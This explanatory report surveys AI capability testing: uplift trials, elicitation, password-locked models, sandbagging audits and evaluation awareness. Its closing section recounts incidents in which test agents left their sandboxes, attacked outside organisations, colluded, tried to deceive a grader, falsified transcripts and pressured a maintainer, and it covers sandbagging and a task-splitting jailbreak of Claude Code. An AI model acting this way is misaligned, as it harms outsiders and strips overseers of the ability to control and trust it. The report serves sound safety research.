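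The trials' success rates also don't measure how many people would try. If models encouraged twice as many people to attempt something, the expected number of successes would double even if each person's chance stayed at 6%. Five people in the control group completed the core sequence without a model, although they had a working laboratory and a stocked inventory that a terrorist would have to obtain.

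### Plans on paper

Trials of written planning are cheaper and quicker, and their results have changed more over time. RAND, a policy research organisation, and OpenAI published such studies in early 2024. RAND's study compared plans for a biological attack that teams wrote with and without language models, and found no statistically significant difference. OpenAI's study, which used GPT-4, found improvements too small to be conclusive.

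Anthropic later ran several similar trials, including one for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In July 2025 the institute listed a human uplift trial for only one of the seven developers it assessed, Anthropic.

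Participants with access to Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the control group and had substantially fewer critical failures, which are errors serious enough to make the plan fail. Anthropic contrasts this with the null result of a similar experiment in 2023 and attributes the change to better models. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change is due to the model.

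Trials with small groups can reliably detect only very large effects. With ten people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the groups differ by about 1.3 standard deviations, which means the average person with the model does better than about nine in ten of the people without it. If such a trial finds a difference, the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Finding no difference is only weak evidence that the model has no effect.

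On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Claude Opus 4 did better than experts on 17, one fewer than its predecessor and well short of the 27 that Anthropic had set as its level of concern. Anthropic considered these scores unreliable because they depended on human graders. But if it had relied on this set alone, it would have seen no progress in the model, even though the model had helped people substantially with their plans.

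By 2026 Anthropic was running a virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the company's safety report, says that participants' plans contained an average of 4.3 critical failures (mistakes that would make a real project fail) with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of Mythos Preview.

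### Where paper and bench disagree

Two studies with largely the same generation of models reached very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered biology questions and did design and coding tasks on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. In the other study, done in a laboratory, the comparable estimate per task was 1.42.

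Both studies mostly used models from mid-2025, so the gap probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. On a computer, a model can often produce the whole answer, and the participant only has to copy it out. In a laboratory, the participant has to turn the answer into physical actions, notice when something has gone wrong and work out why. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette, which is hard to convey in text.

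But hands-on skill does not explain all of the results. Researchers had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, which takes sterile technique and practised visual judgement, yet more than half the control group managed it. In a 2024 Anthropic pilot with eight people, everybody also did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work, and the model made no visible difference.

Assembling DNA was the only one of the five tasks where the model group did worse than the control group, although it depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials, which a language model might be expected to help with. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not tell. The model group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but did not get the right materials any sooner.

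The two kinds of trial also cover different parts of the route to a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, while Anthropic's trial was about how somebody would acquire a weapon. A model could help a great deal with acquisition but very little with laboratory work. A lack of laboratory skill would then still limit a novice, but a group that already included a competent biologist might benefit from the model's help with acquisition.

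### When the participant is the target

In a persuasion trial, the model tries to persuade the participants themselves. Researchers can therefore run tests that closely resemble real-world persuasion, as long as they choose a topic on which changing someone's mind does no harm.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations in total. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Nobody was told whether their partner was human.

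The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | Models' lead (points) |
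|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place, but they still did worse than it. They drew level only when the researchers limited the AI to human-length messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

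Groups of persuaders that made more claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were as likely to sway people as accurate ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports similar findings from earlier experiments, in which factual detail mattered more than tailoring the message to the individual.

The models also had an advantage in changing people's behaviour. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased them by 6.6 pence.

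Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. There was no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

These results are far more precise than those of the laboratory trial because a typical conversation took 14 minutes, compared with eight weeks in the laboratory, and every participant contributed a score, whereas successes in the laboratory were rare. They show that models can out-argue experts in text when a paid volunteer agrees to a long conversation, but not how many voters a campaign could win over, since most people would not give a stranger 14 minutes and a friend might be more persuasive than a model or an expert.

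### Old models, harmless tasks and average users

Laboratory trials take so long that developers have already replaced the tested models by the time the results are published. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. Newer models score higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, but the trial cannot show whether that improvement would help a novice in the laboratory. A developer who cites the trial as evidence about a current model therefore has to argue that novices still face the same obstacles.

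Researchers cannot ethically or legally have participants perform the real task, so Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus, deliberately chose tasks that did not add up to a usable process, and simplified some of the work. A real attempt would be harder in most of these respects. However, participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, which probably made the trial harder than a real attempt in these respects.

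The results for novices also do not carry over to people with training. The same model might help a biologist more, because a biologist knows which questions to ask and can recognise a bad answer. But it might also help less, because the biologist already knows much of the information it can provide. There is less evidence about experts than about novices. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic relied partly on one specialist, who spent two days questioning the model about the design of biological weapons and judged that it was unlikely to give experts a substantially concerning amount of help.

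Finally, a trial measures how much help its participants manage to get from a model. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a dish of cells might have given the model more information than a beginner's description. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so the novices sometimes made the answers worse.

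An attacker with months to practise, or with an agent that asks for the photograph itself, could get more from the same model. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

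## Experiments on how much ability a test can miss

The novices in these trials often got less out of a model than it was capable of, and professional testers may too. To find out how much testers miss, researchers give one model the same tasks under different conditions, or hide an ability in a model and check whether a test finds it.

### One model, two very different scores

In early 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that includes small programs with planted flaws. The model has to supply an input that triggers the flaw. On one group of these tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on average. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

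Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model was shown a whole program and had to give a single answer in a fixed format, with no room to reason or try anything out. They built a system called Naptime, in which the model could reason at length, look through the code, run scripts, watch the program in a debugger and check whether an answer worked. They also ran each task several times from scratch, because the models were bad at exploring several ideas within one attempt. The table gives average scores, which include partial credit.

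| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |

With one attempt at the original prompt, all four models appeared equally unable to do the tasks, so the test could not distinguish a model that could do every task from one that could do about a fifth of them. Retrying alone helped little and produced only partial successes.

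The original prompt did not tell the models to exploit a flaw. Adding a sentence telling them to raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 26% to as much as 72%.

The gap was smaller on a second, harder group of tasks. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 16% to 76% over 20 attempts, but some of these tasks had an easy solution that the designers had not intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the model scored 55% with Naptime, compared with 32% with the original prompt over the same number of attempts.

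GPT-4 Turbo's score of 100% shows that its original 5% was no evidence of inability. Glazunov and Brand cautioned, however, that these tasks leave out much of real security research, where the hard part is often deciding where to look. The 100% score therefore does not show that the model was dangerous.

### Why a measured ability has a date

GPT-4 Turbo's score rose within months, although the model had stayed the same. Davidson, Denain and colleagues had already collected many examples of such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). The gains came from improvements that people can add to a finished model: tools, better prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing the best of many answers, and fine-tuning on better data.

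To compare gains on different tests, the researchers converted each one into the increase in training compute that would produce the same gain. Suppose a model trained with computing power C scores higher once it has a web browser, and a model without the browser would need to be trained with computing power C′ to match that score. The compute-equivalent gain is then C′/C. Most of the improvements had a gain above 5, and many above 20.

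Researchers fine-tuned a small model, Toolformer, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the computing power used in the model's original training. Toolformer then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computing power.

Fine-tuning for these improvements typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000. Many organisations that could not train such a model could afford that.

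The individual estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's published results rather than running their own experiments. Each gain also applies only to particular tests, so a gain of 20 in arithmetic does not imply the same gain on other tasks. Nobody knows how far the gains add up when several improvements are combined. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so outsiders who add the same techniques again will probably gain less than they would have in 2023.

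A capability score therefore describes a model together with the tools, prompts and budget available at the time of the test. If better tools appear later, the developer of a closed model can repeat the test and strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights cannot withdraw them, and so has to judge before release what other people will add to the model.

Davidson and colleagues also recommend a safety margin. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues allows for about a tenth of the original training compute, which would roughly cover even the most compute-intensive fine-tuning in the 2023 survey. It would not cover a cleverer way of using the same compute, which is why their sketch also has a time limit.

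### How scores rise with computing time

Testers also decide how long a model may work on each task, usually by limiting the number of tokens it can read and write. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these limits far above the usual ones. They let the models submit answers repeatedly and summarise earlier work when it grew too long. The table shows the average gain for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

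| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
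| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a lot between models. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so it represents between one and two extra problems solved. The gains on the two programming tests were small partly because their limits started high and less than doubled. On HealthBench, by contrast, more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference.

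Cyber tasks were among those where more time helped most. On AISI's set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, 20 times the limit AISI uses when it compares models over the years. "Still improving" here means gaining at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. That is a low threshold, but it shows that none of the ten scores was the model's maximum.

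With large budgets, newer models generally got further than older ones and could do harder tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. A fixed budget can therefore hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's, and make progress look slower than it is.

Feedback matters as well as time. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model could see whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it could not. Someone breaking into a network gets this kind of feedback just by trying a stolen password, while someone growing a virus may wait days to learn that a step has gone wrong. A test that allows one answer without feedback is therefore likely to understate ability more in hacking than in laboratory work.

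Other experiments have found less benefit from larger budgets. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), models achieved nearly all their successes on hacking tasks within 2.5 million tokens, and doubling that budget added almost nothing. One model often ran out of tokens, yet a much larger budget barely improved its score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with spending, but more expensive runs did not reliably do better on a test of defensive security work.

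These results are compatible, because more time helps only a model that can use it. But a score that has stopped rising is not always the highest the model can reach. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a limit on the number of steps, or poor handling of a long record of earlier work, can also stop a score from rising. They want testers to publish scores over a range of budgets, so that readers can at least see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

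### Recovering an ability that researchers have locked

In all these experiments, nobody knows how much ability remains undiscovered. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities that they had already measured. They trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without using the password. They could compare the results with the model's performance when given the password, a comparison that testers of ordinary models can never make.

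The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. One example cannot teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from.

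The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers from a weaker model, it often ended up better than the weaker model but well short of its own hidden ability, however many examples they used. They note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the testers fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

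If testers have no good examples but can recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the model produced 640 answers in each round, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64. This recovered most of the ability in coding, but it did badly in mathematics when the locked model was so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. If one answer in 10,000 is correct, a round of 640 has about a 6% chance of containing a correct answer.

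Examples from one area often unlocked others too. Training on one kind of mathematics problem restored performance on the rest, and this mostly worked even when each area had its own password. But examples from an area that had never been locked did little to unlock the others. This matters in biology, where testers would prefer to train on harmless tasks. A model that underperforms only on dangerous tasks might already do the harmless ones well, and training on those would then leave its performance on the dangerous ones unchanged.

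A hidden ability that arose by accident could be harder to recover than one that researchers locked at the end of training. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover the ability. The experiments also covered only abilities that the right prompt could bring out, so they did not measure what better tools would add.

The method is least reliable for abilities that nobody can demonstrate, which is where it would be most useful. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a hypothetical language model that has also been trained on genetic data and notices biological threats that people have missed. Experts could demonstrate some other dangerous tasks, but doing so would be too risky or illegal.

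### OpenAI's worst-case version of its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone could fine-tune. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before the release, the company tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. The researchers assumed an attacker with skilled staff, relevant data and millions of dollars for computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

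The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its other abilities. They then trained one version for biology, on web research and finding errors in laboratory procedures, and another for cyber-security, on 264 hacking puzzles.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, and the fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and overall it performed worse than OpenAI's o3 model.

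The cyber version hardly improved. Neither it nor o3 ever completed any of OpenAI's practice networks without hints. It failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches, problems that had little to do with security. The researchers also tried training on worked examples and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, but no method added more than four percentage points.

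Retrying had more potential to improve the model's results. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts unnoticed, but so many failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cyber-security. For an open-weight model, this is better evidence than a test of how often the released version refuses.

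However, part of Wallace and colleagues' argument is that the fine-tuned model is weaker than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High". Any mistake in that judgement therefore carries over to the judgement about gpt-oss.

The researchers also found that other open-weight models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests. They had not fine-tuned those other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from them, which would make the added risk from gpt-oss even smaller. But they warn that a series of releases, each only slightly stronger than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any single release appearing to matter.

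They also list reasons they may not have reached the limit of the model's abilities. Their training data was small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolding was simple, and they did not put back the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The study shows what a well-funded team could achieve with OpenAI's own methods in 2025. This is a much stronger test than prompting, but it still gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

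### Models that recognise a test

In the experiments described so far, tests missed ability because of the testers' own methods. A model might also perform below its ability because it recognises that it is being tested, and researchers have begun to measure how well models can recognise tests.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines the internal activity of six models as they read prompts from tests and prompts from ordinary use. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that uses this activity to estimate which kind of prompt the model is reading. Given one random prompt of each kind, the probe picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing.

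This result shows that the model contains the information, but not that it uses it. The probe may be detecting a difference in style, since test questions are often tidier than real ones. But *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across the model families it examined, larger models were better at detecting tests, and that the improvement followed a regular curve.

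Some models also remark on being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised alignment tests and often identified their exact purpose. In 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus said, without prompting, that it might be being tested while it was looking for a piece of information in a long text.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported evaluation awareness in their own models, but their figures are hard to compare. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, some such reports measure a model's internal activity and others measure what it writes. A model may detect that it is being tested without its output mentioning this, so a low rate of written remarks is weak evidence that it has not detected the test.

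Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, say that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. For a capability test to miss an ability in this way, the model must recognise the test, be disposed to look weak, and control its performance well enough to do so convincingly. Awareness is a more direct problem for propensity tests, in which a model only has to behave well during the test.

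A model that could barely tell tests from ordinary use would also often underperform for real users if it held back when it suspected a test, and the developer might notice the inconsistency. However, a model could treat every situation as a test until it encountered something that no tester could have faked.

### Searching for models that hold back

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether experts can tell when a model is underperforming. The researchers came from AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research organisation. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests than they could have. A second team had to find those two without knowing how the first team had made the models.

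The second team had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, when calling every model honest would have got three right. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones as underperforming.

The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the underperformer it had missed, but still got three of the five wrong. Taylor and colleagues say probes of internal activity showed more promise than studying answers, though the probes also raised false alarms. They analysed further methods after the game, when everyone knew which models were which, and did not find strong evidence that any of them would have enabled the team to win.

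The training results were more encouraging. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every model that was holding back. Training only to remove refusals did not restore it, and neither did training on demonstrations of tasks on which the model was already doing its best. This last result matches what Greenblatt and colleagues found with areas they had never locked.

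Fine-tuning on demonstrations sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a rise did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to detect sandbagging, but it can still show developers what a model can do. If the model scores high after fine-tuning, it has the ability, whatever the reason for its earlier score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the test task itself to remove any sandbagging, even when they cannot detect it.

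One team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate how often such methods would work. Researchers had also trained the models directly to underperform. A model that underperformed strategically without such training might be easier to catch if its written reasoning revealed the strategy, or harder if it adapted to the testers' methods. Careless training can also cause underperformance that isn't strategic. For example, a developer who trains a model to stop openly refusing may end up with one that answers badly instead.

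### The circularity objection

Developers turned to capability tests because training could not guarantee how a model would behave. But a test measures a model's full ability only if the model makes a full effort, and training cannot guarantee that either. A model that would mislead its developer about its aims might also mislead it about its skills by deliberately doing badly on the test.

The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being able to carry out an attack, and a test would catch 99% of able models if they all tried. A model that fails has about a 0.4% chance of being able. If one able model in ten successfully holds back, the test catches only about 89% of able models, and the chance after a failure rises to about 4.5%. Better tools and bigger budgets cannot bring it much lower, because even a test that caught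 every able model that tried would leave about 4%. With a weaker test, one that would catch 80% of able models if they tried, the chance rises only from about 8% to 11%, so doubts about a model's honesty matter more for stronger tests.

However, fine-tuning requires much less trust than a guarantee of good behaviour. The guarantee has to hold for every prompt for as long as the model is in use, while a fine-tuning test needs only a few training runs, which the testers control and can repeat. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated answer more likely, and it does not depend on the model's cooperation. Fine-tuning could therefore greatly reduce the one-in-ten figure above, even if the testers learned nothing about what the model was disposed to do.

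Testers can also check whether a model's results are consistent. They can compare its scores on easy and hard versions of a task, its scores before and after a demonstration too short to teach the skill, and its scores with those of its predecessors and of copies saved partway through training. A model that holds back has to make all of these results plausible together. But the testers in Taylor's game had a weaker, honest model for comparison and were still misled, so these checks are better for finding reasons to suspect a model than for ruling out that it is holding back.

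This reply seems right for tasks that people can demonstrate, and it makes the argument much less circular. It still assumes that the model cannot resist being trained. That is also a claim about what a model can't do, but it is narrower than the claim that a model can't break into a network and, for present models, more plausible. The evidence for it comes from models that researchers had made underperform, and none of those models was trying to protect a secret.

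The objection still largely holds for tasks that nobody can demonstrate, because testers can then use only reinforcement learning and prompting, and both depend on the model trying.

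## Incidents during testing and in real use

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within a few weeks, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that agents in their own tests had also targeted outsiders. Practice networks lack much of what an attacker meets in a real company, so these incidents are evidence about whether abilities measured in tests carry over to real networks. They also show that the test itself can do harm, a risk that the inability argument mostly leaves out.

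### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to exploit it. An agent that succeeds obtains a hidden piece of text, called a flag, and submits it as proof. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. OpenAI says in its technical report of August 2026 that it ran both models without the cyber classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that protect its products. The agents had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service for installing software.

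Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, reconstructed the agents' behaviour from about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told the agents to use only the specified flaw and had warned them that any other approach would fail. In many tasks, however, nobody can get the flag through that flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

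Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass and found that they could leave messages for each other in the shared service. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so they began looking for a way to deceive the grader. Some thought Hugging Face might hold clues to how it worked.

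Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in the attack. They used flaws in Hugging Face's software and login details they had found exposed on the internet to gain administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure and copy four private collections of code. The agents were trying to deceive a grader that did not exist. OpenAI had not set up any check of the transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

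Investigators broadly agree that the agents were trying to get a passing score. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. METR also concluded that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong singled out one agent that declined because it judged the activity malicious.

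The agents also learned to falsify the record of the commands they ran. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, though every case it saw was a small trial of the technique. This matters for capability tests in general because testers rely on transcripts to tell whether an agent succeeded honestly or cheated.

### Three breaches, then a fourth

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

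In an assessment published in September, Anthropic says that one outside partner had built all the tests involved. The prompts described a fictional target and did not list which systems Claude was allowed to attack. They also stated that there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off its cyber safeguards, as is usual in such tests.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped after identifying the accounts as real. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the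 transcript, the model usually continued the attack.

In July, Anthropic described these events as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it could see was simulated. Anthropic no longer accepts that explanation for Mythos 5. When researchers edited the transcript to make the signs of a real network clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but continued to attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the earlier context, were much more likely to identify it as real.

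Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic also says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. Opus 4.7 was somewhat different because it knew the company was real and assumed it had permission. It was much less likely to attack when there were clues that it did not have permission.

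### AISI's own incident

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of their testing systems. They stopped all related tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

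In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents reused its accounts.

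AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had to break out of anything. Some prompts also contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed for the intended solution.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards switched off | Cyber classifiers, product instructions and automatic review | Cyber safeguards | Developers' cyber classifiers |
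| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What testers told the agents | Use only the specified flaw | There is no internet access; no list of permitted targets | Solve the exercise; no specific ban on using the open internet or deceiving people |
| Investigators' view of motive | To pass, mainly by learning how the grader worked | To finish the exercise, with biased reasoning and recklessness | To finish the exercise; unclear when the agent knew its targets were real |

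### Whether earlier tests gave warning

Tests had given some warning that Mythos 5 could break into a real system. By May 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed attacks on AISI's first two ranges. When the Hugging Face attack took place, OpenAI was still measuring the abilities of the research model that powered about 95% of the agents involved.

A low score would have been misleading, however. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model that got through only half of The Last Ones on average and never finished it. The early version was not identical to the one AISI tested, and an organisation with one exposed password may be much easier to break into than a practice network.

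Scores for single agents can also understate what a group can do. METR judged that the agents on the message board did things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone, even over a very long run. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help the others. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran its own code on a Hugging Face machine by reproducing a method that another agent had found. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy range, where the agent in each run had to find its own way in.

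Tests gave much less warning of what the models would do. Anthropic says its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that gave signs of being both simulated and real and that could not be solved by permitted means. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a similar pattern with the earlier model, whose most worrying behaviour appeared only after Anthropic's staff had started using it.

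Testers had seen hints but mostly treated them as problems with scoring or security. In June, METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol properly because the model cheated so often. On 21 July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability tests. The first unsanctioned actions in AISI's own incident took place four days later.

OpenAI had more specific warnings. In May, agents in training used the shared service to exchange messages and reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, and the next day the agents built a new message board.

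OpenAI had asked the first of the May agents to complete a spreadsheet, not to hack anything. The agent could not reach the files it needed, so it tried to get to the internet to fetch them. This weakens OpenAI's description of what happened in July as an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. Impossible hacking tasks may have made the behaviour much worse, but a broken office task had already triggered it. OpenAI also found that some training tasks had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings in this way, which made them more likely to do it again.

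### A spying campaign with a released product

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had misused Claude Code, its publicly available programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The group, which the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had got into a small number of them. The operators divided the attack into harmless-looking pieces and told Claude it was doing defensive work for a security firm.

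Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details that did not work. These details come from Anthropic, which had reasons to publicise its investigation and to play down the failure of its safeguards.

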